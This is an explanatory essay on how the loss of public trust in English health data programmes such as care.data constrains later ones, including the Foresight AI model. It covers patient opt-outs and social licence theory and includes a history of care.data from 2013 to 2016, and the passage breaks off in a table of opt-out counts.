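# How loss of public trust in one AI data programme constrains later ones

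## What public data programmes are and how AI uses them

In a public data programme, a government or public body collects, links or shares data about a population for stated purposes, such as planning hospital services, studying a disease or, more recently, training artificial intelligence (AI). The data mostly come from records of everyday activities such as seeing a doctor, paying tax or claiming a benefit. Most large programmes rely on a legal power rather than asking each person for consent. They still need continuing acceptance from the public and from the professionals who keep the records. Researchers call this acceptance social licence. When a programme loses it, people's objections can stay in force after the programme ends and limit what later programmes can do.

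In May 2021 the government launched a plan to copy coded records from England's general practitioner (GP) practices, the family doctors' surgeries where almost everyone in the country registers, into one national database. A patient who disliked the plan could give her practice a form refusing to let her record leave it. If she did so in June 2021, her refusal stayed on file even though the plan soon stalled. In May 2025 researchers announced Foresight, an AI model that predicts patients' future health. Its training data included GP records that NHS England, the national body for the National Health Service (NHS), had been collecting since 2020 for work on COVID-19, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The patient's practice would have left her out of that collection from the time it entered her form. Anything her doctor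 recorded afterwards would therefore be missing from Foresight's training data, though nobody asked her about Foresight and she might not have objected to it.

### Who holds the records

England has no single medical record. Each GP practice keeps the records of its own patients, and Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) counted 6,587 practices in *NHS national data opt-outs*. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, keep hospital records and send NHS England a coded entry for every admission.

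Under data protection law, the data controller is the body that decides why and how personal data are used. For a GP record, the controller is the practice. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, writes in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the partners who own a practice decide which data leave it and are legally responsible for that decision. The companies that supply the practice's software are data processors, which may act only on the practice's instructions.

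When a GP practice's records are copied to a national data programme, control of the copy passes to the bodies that receive it, as happened with the COVID-19 collection. NHS England's *General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR)*, a handbook for people who work with the data, describes the process. The practice first accepts an invitation to take part, although a government direction obliges it to supply the data anyway. The software supplier then filters the records. It skips patients with a recorded refusal, leaves out free-text notes and attached documents, and takes only entries whose clinical codes appear on a list of about 34,000, out of more than 900,000 codes. When the file arrives, NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care become its joint controllers. The practice remains controller of the original records but not of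 the copy, although NHS England has agreed to consult the two main doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, on every request to use it.

In September 2020, the collection covered 97.5% of practices and 93.5% of registered patients, according to *Understanding the GDPPR dataset*, a guide from UK LLC, a research service that links long-running population studies to official records.

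### Secondary use and de-identification

A GP enters "type 2 diabetes" in a record to treat the patient. Using that entry for anything other than the patient's own care is a secondary use. Examples include paying the practice, estimating how many eye clinics a county needs, testing whether a drug works, and training a model.

Public bodies normally limit secondary uses of data to stated purposes. NHS England's *GPES data for pandemic planning and research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)* lists two for the COVID-19 collection. One is planning and research into COVID-19, and the other, since 2026, is approved health studies whose participants have consented. The COVID-19 purpose is broad because it includes people's access to health services "as a direct or indirect result of COVID-19", which could describe a good deal of ordinary health research. Much of the later argument over Foresight was about whether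 a model for predicting illness in general fell under that purpose.

De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers. NHS England receives the GP data with name, address, date of birth and NHS number attached, then replaces these identifiers with pseudonyms, which are strings of characters that stand for a person without naming them. Each outside user gets a different set of pseudonyms, so two users cannot simply match their files. NHS England can reverse the process where it has approved a reason to do so. De-identified data are therefore not the same as anonymous data, and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, treats pseudonymised data as personal data. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), a briefing from medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality, relies heavily on this point.

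Removing names also leaves the medical history in place, and that can identify a patient. The dates of two births, a broken hip and a rare diagnosis may together fit only one woman in a town. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged this risk in remarks that ZME Science reported: "It's very hard with rich health data to give 100 per cent certainty". NHS England therefore adds a second layer of protection called a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse the records and staff check any results before they leave. Much of the privacy protection comes from these controls rather than from removing names.

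### The two English refusals

Patients in England can refuse secondary use in two ways, and the difference between them decides who is in a dataset like Foresight's.

The type 1 opt-out stops a patient's record from leaving her GP practice. She fills in a paper form, and the practice enters a code in her record. The national data opt-out applies later, when an organisation wants to use the data. The patient sets it herself, and it goes on a central register that health and care organisations must check before they use confidential patient information for research or planning.

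| | Type 1 opt-out | National data opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers it | The GP practice, from the patient's paper form | The patient, online, by phone or in the NHS App, from the age of 13 |
| Where it sits | In the GP record | Against the NHS number on the Spine, the NHS's central computer system |
| What it covers | Identifiable GP records leaving the practice for purposes beyond care | Confidential patient information from any health or adult social care body in England |
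| Main gaps | Hospital records and everything else from outside the practice | Anonymised data, data that the law requires a body to supply, public-interest disclosures, two disease registers |
| Effect on the COVID-19 GP collection | Keeps the record out | Does not keep the record out |
| If the patient later consents to a study | GP data from that collection still missing | Consent overrides the opt-out |

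Suppose a second patient objected to the 2021 plan in the same week as the first, for the same reasons, but registered a national data opt-out on the NHS website. Her GP record would still have gone into the COVID-19 collection. NHS England's (2026) notice to patients explains that practices must supply those data by law, and that the national opt-out does not apply to data required by law. By the same logic, the legal requirement should override type 1 opt-outs too, but NHS England agreed with the doctors' bodies and the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health data, that it would respect them. The first patient's data are therefore left out because of an agreement that a later government could withdraw without changing the opt-out itself.

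The second patient's refusal also did not help her once the data had arrived. According to DESIblitz, NHS England's position was that opt-outs other than the GP one did not apply to Foresight because the data were de-identified. Yet Tazare and colleagues describe the national opt-out as applying to most planning and research, including tightly regulated de-identified datasets. Both descriptions can be right, because whether an opt-out applies depends on the legal route used to share a particular dataset. A patient cannot practically work that out in advance, and many practice staff would struggle to help her. *What we discovered when designing an opt-out service*, by Thorne-Marsh, the manager in charge of redesigning the system, reports a survey in which a third of practice staff did not know what a type 1 opt-out was.

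A type 1 refusal affects only later sharing. Under the 2021 plan, according to Glastonbury Surgery's notice to patients, refusing after sharing had begun would stop new data from leaving, but the national body would keep what it already had. For the COVID-19 collection, NHS England's handbook provides for leaving refusers out of each extraction but sets no rule for deleting earlier copies. The first extraction, in 2020, took the full history of the relevant parts of each record. The collection may therefore include the data of the patient who refused in June 2021 up to that month, but not after it. NHS England has said that people who refused to share their GP data are not in Foresight, which would be true of her only if someone also filtered out the older copy.

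Neither refusal expires. NHS England says a national data opt-out stays on the Spine, even after the patient's death, unless the patient changed it while alive. Some opt-outs predate the register. Before 2018, patients could lodge a "type 2" objection with their GP, and many did so in 2014 over an earlier scheme, care.data. NHS Digital, since absorbed into NHS England, automatically converted all of these when the national opt-out began, according to its *Read more about the collection and conversion of type 2 opt-outs*. Patients who objected this way over care.data and have not changed their choice are therefore still opted out.

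In February 2026, NHS England began offering GP data from the COVID-19 collection to studies whose volunteers had agreed to it. Volunteers with a type 1 opt-out are left out even if they have given explicit consent, because NHS England never collected their data and has nothing to share, according to its *GP Data for Consented Research Service*. An objection to one scheme in 2021 can therefore exclude people from another that they agree to join five years later. By March 2025, about 2.0 million people (3.3% of patients) had a type 1 opt-out and about 3.5 million had a national one, according to medConfidential. Researchers disagree about how much opt-outs on this scale damage the data.

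### Training a model and running software

"Using patient data for AI" covers two activities that affect a patient quite differently.

One use of the data is to run software on records to get a job done. The Federated Data Platform, which NHS England bought from the American company Palantir, is an example. It connects data that hospital trusts and regional health boards hold separately, so that managers can plan services and run them day to day. The software may or may not contain AI. Objections to it tend to concern who can see the records and who supplies the system. If a trust removes a patient's record from the source, the next query runs without it.

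The other is training, in which developers use records to build the model. Foresight predicts the next medical event in a patient's timeline, much as a phone suggests the next word in a message. The developers feed it the start of a timeline, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure, a prescription and a hospital admission, and the model assigns a probability to each event that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with what happened to the patient, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the true event would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across the whole dataset. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the dataset contains more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from about 57 million people, between November 2018 and December 2023.

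A trained model consists of parameters that each record has slightly altered, and it no longer needs the records themselves. Deleting a patient's record from the dataset after training therefore doesn't change the model. Developers could remove her record's influence by retraining the model from the start without it, so ZME Science overstates the difficulty when it calls removal "impossible". They would have to pay for the computing again, both for her and for each later person who refused. Cheaper techniques for removing one record's influence exist, but their results are uncertain.

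Such a model usually retains very little about any one person, because one timeline among 57 million barely changes its parameters. It mostly learns general patterns, for instance that one kind of diagnosis often precedes another. Unusual histories are the exception, because few other records resemble them and the model can end up memorising the sequence more or less whole. Researchers can check for this by prompting a model with part of a real history and seeing whether it completes the rest. This contradicts the argument in medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that very large models embed patient data "in a way no one can check". According to DESIblitz, Foresight's developers had not yet run such a check in 2025.

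An opt-out that applies to the dataset therefore keeps a person's data out of a model only if they register it before training starts. Opting out later protects them only from future models. Developers seldom announce a model before they train it, so the people who stay out are mostly those who had already opted out for another reason. Neither English opt-out applies to a patient's own care, so if doctors ever adopt a tool like Foresight, they could still use it on the records of patients who had kept their data out of its training.

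### The English sequence in dates

- 2013–2016: care.data, a plan for a national database of GP and hospital records, which the NHS cancelled after an official review, as *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024) recounts.
- 2015: the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agrees to share patient records with Google's AI company DeepMind for an app that warns clinicians of kidney injury.
- 25 May 2018: the national data opt-out begins.
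- 12 May 2021: the government launches General Practice Data for Planning and Research, the GP data plan that the patient in the opening example refused.
- 2023: NHS England awards Palantir a £330 million contract to build and run the Federated Data Platform.
- May 2025: King's College London and University College London announce Foresight, which NHS England pauses within about a month.

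## What a social licence is and what the theory claims

In 2014 care.data had a legal basis. Parliament had empowered a national body to take GP records, and NHS contracts obliged practices to supply them unless a patient opted out. NHS England still suspended the scheme that February, within weeks of starting to tell the public about it. Researchers have used the theory of social licence to explain how a lawful programme can fail. According to the theory, people can make an organisation's work slow, expensive or impossible by withdrawing their acceptance, even if the law permits the work.

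### Licence and mandate

The theory draws on two bodies of writing that developed separately. The older is the sociology of professions, particularly the work of the American sociologist Everett Hughes in the 1950s. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) summarises the two terms Hughes used. A licence is society's permission for an occupation to carry out particular activities, and a mandate is the occupation's own claim to define proper conduct in its work.

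A GP has a licence to ask a stranger to undress or to say how much she drinks, because patients accept such requests from a doctor. Doctors' professional bodies exercise a mandate when they define what counts as a breach of confidence. A programme that copies GP records for research uses information that patients disclosed under a licence they gave to their GP, not to the programme. It also changes the confidentiality rules over which doctors claim authority. On Hughes's account, doctors are therefore as likely to object as patients are.

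### The licence to operate

The business version of the idea is more recent and has no clear author. Many writers credit Jim Cooney, a Canadian mining executive, with coining "social licence to operate" in 1997, but Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found a banker, an oil executive and a doctoral student in education using the phrase by 1996, all as if readers would already know it. He thinks the Tomorrow's Company Inquiry, a study of British business that the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995, probably helped spread the idea. The inquiry's final report used "licence to operate" 14 times without defining it. A few years later, managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition of social licence. One told a newspaper that they "could not find one, so we made one up". They defined it as meeting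 social expectations beyond the law.

Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, also wrote in 1993 that the behaviour of business as a whole would affect each company's licence. If he was right, a company can lose acceptance because of something a competitor did, and the same could be true of data programmes.

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, were among the first academics to study the idea closely. They asked why pulp and paper manufacturers often did more to protect the environment than the law required. In their account, a company has to satisfy regulators, investors and the society around it, and each can constrain what it does. Residents and campaigners can damage the company's reputation, push regulators to enforce existing rules, and press for stricter terms in the next permit, although they cannot revoke a permit themselves. The journal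 version, *Social license and environmental protection* (2004), defines the licence by the expectations of societies "or influential elements within them", whether or not the law includes those expectations. This definition is more about pressure than approval, so a small group with a good lawyer may have more influence than a large majority that is content with the company.

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the mining industry, described a social licence as a series of levels. At the lowest level, the community withholds or withdraws the licence. Above that come acceptance, approval and finally identification, where people regard the project as partly their own. A company moves up the levels by establishing legitimacy, then credibility, then trust. *Communication strategies of the Cañariaco Project and the Environmental Perception of Citizens* (2026), a study of a mining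 project in Peru, defines these three terms. An activity is legitimate if people see it as appropriate and respectful of shared norms, and a company is credible if it does what it says. Trusting a company means accepting that its behaviour could hurt you.

The levels are useful for medical data because they distinguish between people who would all answer "yes" in a poll. A patient who has never thought about secondary use and a volunteer who gives blood to a research study every year both "accept" it, but the patient may change her mind after one news story. Legitimacy can also exist without agreement. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* (2021) notes that people may obey a law they consider legitimate while disliking its content. So a patient can think NHS England is entitled to run a data programme and still refuse to take part.

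### What surveys and an experiment found

In 2014 the Australian researchers Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang turned the idea into a statistical model that others could test. They asked people living near resource projects about their contact with the company, the fairness of its decision-making, its effects on local life, their trust in it and their acceptance of it. They then fitted two linked equations, which in simplified form are:

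trust = a × contact + b × fairness + c × impacts

acceptance = d × trust + e × impacts

The letters are weights the researchers estimate from the answers. Fairness appears only in the equation for trust, so its effect on acceptance is b multiplied by d. If b were 0.5 and d were 0.6, a one-point rise in perceived fairness would go with a 0.3-point rise in acceptance. Moffat and Zhang found that the direct effect of impacts, e, was small. People who trusted the company tended to accept the project, and the project's impacts on local life affected acceptance mostly through that trust.

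*On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020), a master's thesis, fitted the same model to answers from 403 people living near a mine in southern Portugal and found a similar pattern. Respondents gave the mine an average approval of 8.2 out of 10, although about half said the company had never contacted them. They trusted the company's competence (8.5) more than its integrity (7.1). These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because each person answered every question in one interview and a single question measured approval. Someone who already likes the mine may give high marks for fairness, trust and approval alike. If so, the model describes a general attitude to the mine, and fair treatment may not have caused any of the trust or approval.

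An experiment can separate the causes of people's attitudes from their general mood. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, ran one for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 1,221 people from regional Australia to imagine that a company planned to open a mine nearby. Everyone read a letter from the fictional company. Each letter randomly included one, both or neither of two additions: a statement that the mine would bring 200 to 400 lasting jobs, and an account of how government would oversee the mine and how residents could take part in decisions. The researchers also varied what the mine would extract: iron ore, coal, metals for technology, or coal seam gas.

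The information about oversight and participation raised trust in the company from 4.0 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, and acceptance of the mine from 4.2 to 4.4. It also slightly reduced people's intention to oppose the project. The information about jobs made people think the benefits were larger and more fairly shared, but had no significant effect on trust or acceptance. Letters with both kinds of information did no better than letters about oversight alone.

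This supports the theory's claim that people respond to how an organisation makes decisions as well as to what they stand to gain. But the information on oversight had a small effect, less than half the difference in acceptance between iron ore and coal seam gas, which was about half a point. Perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance when McCrea and colleagues fitted a path model to the same answers, so the experiment doesn't show that benefits are unimportant. The jobs message had raised perceived benefits by only 0.2 points, probably too little to affect anything else, and the researchers suggest that it was the weaker message.

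People may also respond more to taking part in a process than to hearing that one exists. *Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects* (2026) reports that people who had joined a consultation were more likely to feel heard and to think that the benefits were fairly shared. Knowing about environmental assessments or licensing bodies made no difference to acceptance. The samples were small, and people who already like a project may be more likely to attend its meetings. Still, a data programme should not assume that publishing its approval procedures will reassure many patients.

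### From mines to medical records

Carter and colleagues applied both versions of the idea to care.data. They argued that legal authority does not necessarily bring legitimacy, because patients and doctors may still regard data collection as wrong even if a parliamentary majority has passed a law permitting it. They traced care.data's trouble to weak assurances, a break with what patients expected of GPs, and doubt about whether the scheme served the public good.

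The argument starts from earlier research on why people join medical studies. Volunteers rely on cues, such as who is asking, whether the institution has a good name, and whether the work seems worthwhile, and they rarely read a consent form in detail. The form matters mostly as a sign that someone is taking their protection seriously. So a volunteer in an ordinary study can know very little about how the research is regulated and still be comfortable taking part. A national data programme removes most of these cues. No familiar person asks, the research questions have not been set yet, and the patient may learn of the scheme from a leaflet or a newspaper.

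Carter and colleagues derive three conditions for a social licence. The relationship must be reciprocal, which begins with communication in both directions, the organisation must not exploit people, and the work must serve the public good. They call these conditions necessary and "hopefully sufficient". That caution is fair, because the conditions come from studies of people who had been asked to join something, and nobody had tested them on a population whose records a government collects by default.

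The comparison with mining is also imperfect. A mining company needs access to a particular place, and its neighbours can block the road. A government already has the legal power to take health records, but it doesn't control the people who produce them. Patients can opt out or tell their doctors less, and practices can delay. These actions can obstruct a health data programme much as a blocked road obstructs a mine, but thousands of people may take them separately and without any visible protest.

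### Trust and trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that an institution should try to be trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and should give people the evidence to judge whether it is. She considers "rebuilding trust", which organisations often promise after losing acceptance, the wrong aim. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, she pointed out that trusting someone who is dishonest or incompetent is a mistake, so more trust is not always better. She doubted that publishing more information would provide that evidence, since a mass of material that nobody can check may hide a deception as easily as expose it. She was also wary of polls on trust, because people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often go on relying on it.

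The CSIRO experiment illustrates her point, although the researchers did not design it to. The mining company was fictional and so had kept no promises, yet a few paragraphs about oversight increased trust in it. Carter and colleagues' work on cues raises the same difficulty, because an organisation can supply reassuring cues without changing how it handles data.

Some distrust may therefore be correct. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue this about AI in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*. They imagine a system that predicts a person's risk of various illnesses and meets every technical and ethical requirement. A health insurer uses it to set premiums. The customer has good reason to distrust the system, because the insurer earns more if the system overestimates her risk, and no improvement to the software would remove that incentive. They also argue that a person can both trust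 and distrust the same system. A patient might trust a model like Foresight to predict illness from hospital records but distrust what a future owner would do with the predictions.

Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often distrust of AI is well founded, but it does affect how to interpret a loss of social licence. Surveys and counts can help show whether the public accepts a programme, but whether it should is a separate question about the programme's conduct, which objections alone do not settle. Explaining the programme better may not end the objections either, because according to the Peruvian study, a community can understand a message perfectly and still disagree with the project.

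### Objections to the theory

Critics ask who is supposed to grant the licence. Vanclay says local communities do, which makes some sense for a mine, but even there, the answer depends on who is asked. McCrea and colleagues compared their regional respondents with city residents who had read the same letter about an iron ore mine two years earlier. The regional group was more favourable overall, though not significantly so on any single measure. A national data programme has no local community to consult because it affects almost everyone, including children and people who have died.

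Carter and colleagues reply that a licence requires a process and a result that reasonable citizens can recognise as defensible even if they disagree, so support need not be unanimous. Someone must still decide who is reasonable. The account by Gunningham and colleagues is more practical, because it identifies the people who matter by what they can do. In England these would be patients who can refuse, practices that control the original records, groups that can go to court, and legislators. This account is a worse guide to fairness, since it leaves out people who lack the means to object.

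A social licence is also hard to measure. Vanclay regards it as a metaphor and says that nobody should try to measure it. He adds that protest shows a community has not granted a licence, but the absence of protest doesn't show that it has. *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), similarly observes that a missing licence is easier to see than an existing one. Experts can misjudge public support, as they did in English health research. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences argued that the public would support wider use of medical records than cautious regulators were allowing, but eight years later the public did not support care.data.

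Survey researchers can answer part of this objection by asking the same questions over many years and looking for a decline before any crisis. CSIRO's *Trends in community wellbeing and local attitudes to coal seam gas development* (2025) covers local attitudes from 2014 to 2024. This approach is harder to apply to data programmes because many patients have no settled attitude to measure. A survey taken before the first bad headline records what people think of an arrangement they have barely heard of.

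The suspicion that social licence is public relations is almost as old as the phrase. In November 1996 a columnist in the British magazine *Investors Chronicle* noted that United Utilities, a water and electricity company, had embraced the idea amid a series of public controversies and had an unusually long list of PR advisers. The subtitle of *The Social Licence to Operate* (2023) includes "industry shield" and "empty buzzword" among the possible descriptions. Defenders such as IHRB answer that a company cannot award itself a licence. Carter and colleagues distinguish real dialogue from campaigns to win support for decisions that experts have already made. These definitions are sound, but an organisation can still run a campaign and call it dialogue. Outsiders can tell the difference by checking whether the consultation changed anything, such as whether the organisation dropped a planned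 use of the data or gave patients a new way to refuse.

For a history of failed programmes, the most important objection to the theory is that it can explain any failure after the event, because it infers whether a programme kept its licence from whether the programme survived. Snashall and Genter (2017), in *Can a social licence to operate be regained once lost?*, attribute the stalemate of the coal seam gas industry in New South Wales to a licence lost through a loss of trust and a lack of perceived fairness. They may well be right, but prices, geology and state politics also affect whether anyone drills for gas, and the stalemate alone cannot show which cause was decisive.

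The theory can be tested, however. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs* draws on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers. Most of them faced only weak social pressure, and ordinary regulation did more to improve their environmental conduct. This negative result makes sense, since people rarely campaign against firms they don't know. To test the theory in the same way on data programmes, researchers have to define what would count as evidence of a lost licence before they check whether a programme failed.

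### Signs that can be counted

Gunningham and colleagues' account of how social pressure works suggests looking for evidence in what people do when they reject a data programme. They can refuse to take part, withhold professional help, go to court or seek a change in the law, and each of these actions leaves a dated record.

| Sign | What to count | When it tends to appear | What else could cause it |
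|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | New opt-outs each month, and people who reverse an earlier one | From the first publicity, often before any data move | An easier form, a campaign, or news about a different scheme |
| Professional cooperation | Practices that decline or delay supplying data; votes and advice from doctors' bodies | Before and during the launch | Workload, a dispute over pay, fear of legal liability |
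| Litigation | Formal complaints and court claims, and their outcomes | After an organisation announces its plans or signs a contract | One determined group with money, without wide support |
| Legislative limits | New laws that restrict purposes, recipients or duration | Late, sometimes after a programme has stalled | Party politics, or an attempt by the government to restore acceptance |

Refusals and professional cooperation are the most useful signs for prediction because they can change while a programme still has time to respond. Court cases and new laws usually come later and are better evidence of the consequences of losing acceptance. No sign is conclusive alone. A rise in opt-outs is more convincing if practices also hesitate to send data in the same months, since patients and doctors object for different reasons and in different ways.

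Low opt-out numbers are harder to interpret than high ones, because patients can refuse only if they know that the programme exists, that they can opt out and which form to use. A low number may mean that people are content or that nobody told them. Researchers can help distinguish the two by also asking people whether they have heard of the programme. If most have, and few opt out although it is easy to do so, that is reasonable evidence of acceptance, at least at Thomson and Boutilier's lowest level.

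The signs also make the theory testable. It predicts that refusals or professional resistance will grow before a lawful programme stalls, and that a programme with little resistance will usually go ahead. The theory would not explain a scheme that collapsed over software or cost while patients and doctors remained calm. A scheme that met heavy resistance and still delivered everything it had planned would be more direct evidence against the theory.

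Testing Goyder's claim that one organisation's conduct affects another's licence requires a comparison over time. If distrust of one programme passes to the next, the later programme should meet more resistance than its design alone would provoke. Experiments can test whether attitudes spread this way. Researchers using the records of real programmes have to separate new opt-outs from the total, because English opt-outs do not expire and the total can stay high for years after new refusals have fallen back to their earlier level.

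## How care.data lost its licence, 2013 to 2016

The legal basis for care.data was the Health and Social Care Act 2012, a bitterly contested law that reorganised the NHS in England. The Act created the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which later became NHS Digital, and allowed NHS England to direct the centre to collect records from anyone providing NHS care. According to Childs and McLeod (2015), in *A case example of public trust in online records*, many doctors and campaigners had fought the Act as a step towards privatisation. Care.data therefore needed the cooperation of some people who already distrusted the law behind it.

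Under the plan, software would copy coded entries from every GP practice once a month. *Care.data and access to UK health records*, by Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, lists these entries as diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure. HSCIC meant to leave out doctors' free-text notes and some sensitive codes, including those for HIV, abortion and fertility treatment. Each record would arrive with the patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, so that HSCIC could link it to the hospital data the NHS had collected since the 1980s. HSCIC would then replace these identifiers with a pseudonym and supply the linked data to approved organisations, which could include companies.

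The Act gave patients no right to refuse. In April 2013 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised them an opt-out, but the Information Commissioner's Office told doctors that it could not regulate the opt-out because data protection law did not provide for it. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection of our data* (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015) cites NHS England's own privacy assessment as showing that HSCIC would still receive the clinical data of patients who opted out, with the identifiers removed.

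NHS England gave the programme six aims. Five concerned the health service: supporting patients' choice, advancing "customer services", promoting transparency, improving outcomes and increasing accountability. The sixth was to encourage economic growth by making the country the first choice for leading research on health services.

### The leaflet and the pause

At first NHS England left practices to inform their patients, and gave the practices little warning and no extra money. Under public pressure, it then sent every household a leaflet in January 2014, which cost about £1.2 million. The Independent Information Governance Oversight Panel, a group under Dame Fiona Caldicott that advised Hunt on confidentiality, considered the leaflet unfit for purpose. NHS England had consulted the panel only after the leaflet went to the printers.

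Opposition grew within weeks. A GP in Oxford threatened to opt out every patient on his list, and the campaign group 38 Degrees threatened to organise refusals. On 17 February the British Medical Association (BMA) warned that patients did not know enough about the scheme. Two days later, according to Childs and McLeod's timeline, NHS England postponed the first collection from April to the autumn. NHS England (2014) said patients needed "more time to learn" about the benefits and their right to object. In the same statement, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and Healthwatch England, the official patients' body, welcomed the delay in similar terms, and neither asked for a change in the scheme's purposes.

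### Three defects

Carter and colleagues wrote during the pause, when NHS England still hoped to restart the programme. They thought care.data had three defects that more time for publicity could not fix on its own.

Carter and colleagues identify a lack of reassuring cues, which they call warrants of trust. The leaflet, *Better information means better care*, supplied few. NHS England addressed it to households instead of named patients, and many people took it for junk mail. The name "care.data" appeared only in a web address for further information. The leaflet described the benefits of sharing data but none of the risks, although HSCIC had acknowledged in 2012 that someone might re-identify patients with rare diseases. It did not make clear who would receive the data or on what terms. It contained no opt-out form, so patients who wanted to refuse had to find out how and then contact their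 practice. Carter and colleagues doubt that the missing details directly caused the damage, but treat the leaflet as evidence that NHS England had misunderstood what people needed to trust the scheme.

The programme also broke with what patients expect of a GP. Practices had to hand over the records of patients who had not opted out, regardless of the GP's view. Yet the GP was still the data controller and had a duty under the Data Protection Act 1998 to tell patients how their information would be used. *Understanding the care.data conundrum* (Vezyridis and Timmons, 2017) describes practices having to explain a programme they knew little about, while facing possible legal liability themselves. NHS England's privacy assessment, dated the same month as the leaflet, warned that "patients may lose trust in the confidential nature of the health service".

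The last defect was doubt about whether care.data served the public good, which Carter and colleagues trace partly to the sixth aim. NHS England was asking patients to contribute to economic growth as well as to better care, without settling which companies could have the data or what the NHS would get in return. Carter and colleagues think a programme with a commercial aim can still have a social licence, but only if people are confident that someone can hold the users of the data to account. Events soon made it harder to have that confidence.

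### Where the hospital data had gone

The NHS had been supplying hospital records to outside organisations for years, and few patients knew. On 24 February 2014, less than a week after the pause, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had given hospital admissions data from 1989 to 2010 to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for people who calculate insurance risks. The actuaries paid an administrative fee of £2,220 and used the data for a report that helped insurers price critical illness cover. In early March an MP criticised the management consultancy PA Consulting for loading hospital data from the same source onto Google's servers.

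Both stories sounded worse than the facts Childs and McLeod give. The data were pseudonymised, the actuaries' body is not a profit-making company, and the Information Centre had written assurances that no Google employee could open the files. The releases were probably legal, according to Childs and McLeod, but still hard to reconcile with a leaflet about better care.

HSCIC asked Sir Nick Partridge, one of its non-executive directors, to examine all the data the Information Centre had released between April 2005 and March 2013. His *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) counted 3,059 releases that carried some risk of identifying people. Universities received 879 of them, the Department of Health and the wider NHS 827, and private companies 588, or about a fifth. In two cases nobody could establish who had received the data. Nine research studies were getting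 information on deaths without the legal approval they needed, and HSCIC suspended their access. Three reinsurance companies, which insure insurers, held data under agreements that ran until 2015 and 2016, and HSCIC asked them to delete it at Partridge's request. A separate office had traced individuals more than 10,000 times for the police, immigration officials and other authorities. It usually passed on only the area where a person was registered with a GP, and never medical details.

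Partridge reported no evidence of malpractice by staff and no complaint from any patient about a breach of confidentiality. He also concluded that the Information Centre had lacked adequate checks and that it was "not clear if data has been released for appropriate purposes in all cases".

PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014) found no "significant or systemic failings". Looking at the same evidence, the campaign group medConfidential called the failures systemic in *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014). PwC had tested about a tenth of the releases. It found the required committee approval for 109 of the 118 sensitive or identifiable ones in its sample, but for none of the seven hospital releases that a contractor, Northgate, had handled before April 2009. PwC could not tell whether the approvals had never existed or the paperwork was missing. It also did not check whether recipients had used the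 data as agreed or destroyed it afterwards. The review therefore showed poor control, but not whether anyone had misused the data.

In May 2014, before the review came out, Parliament passed the Care Act, which limited HSCIC to releasing data for the provision of health care or adult social care and "the promotion of health". Sterckx and colleagues think this wording stops actuaries from using the data to set the terms of life insurance but leaves pharmaceutical companies free to apply for it.

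### Repairs and closure

NHS England spent the rest of 2014 consulting. It held more than 180 meetings and heard from about 3,000 people, who wanted to know who would see the data, why identifiers were necessary and how to opt out. It chose four "pathfinder" areas to try a revised scheme. Patients there would get a personal letter with an opt-out form. Only approved analysts from four public bodies would be able to use the data, and only in a secure room in Leeds.

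These were real concessions, but they came slowly. In December 2014 Caldicott's panel listed 27 questions that the programme's board still had to answer (Digital Health, *Care.data review raises questions*, 2014). In May 2015 Tim Kelsey, the director responsible for care.data, told NHS England's board in a confidential paper, *Care.data Programme Update*, that official reviewers had raised the programme's rating from red to red/amber, which meant that it still had significant problems. In three of the pathfinder areas, 104 practices had volunteered, just under 70% of the total. Writing to every patient in the country, with publicity materials, would cost £18 million, about fifteen times as much as the leaflet. Kelsey suggested that other data schemes could also benefit, because the new materials, like the leaflet that had drawn complaints more than a year earlier, did not mention care.data.

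The pathfinders never collected any data. By October 2015 they were on hold until Caldicott approved the communications plan. Hunt had meanwhile asked her, as the first National Data Guardian, to propose a new system of consent and opt-outs for the whole health service. She published her review on 6 July 2016 and advised the government to consider care.data's future, because her proposals went further than the pathfinders' arrangements. NHS England closed the programme the same day. In their statement, published as the Department of Health's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, ministers said they remained "absolutely committed" to sharing data. They handed the work to another NHS board.

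### How many people refused

HSCIC published no official count of refusals until *Care Information Choices, England* (2016) in April 2016. It then published a count of type 1 codes in *Care Information Choices, May 2016*. Later figures come from NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices Oct 2016* (2016) and a page by the GPs' college, *Type 1 objections and the National Data Opt-Out*.

| Date | Type of refusal | Count | Source |
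|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Type 2: no identifiable data to leave HSCIC | 2.2% of over 56 million patients, or about 1.2 million | HSCIC |
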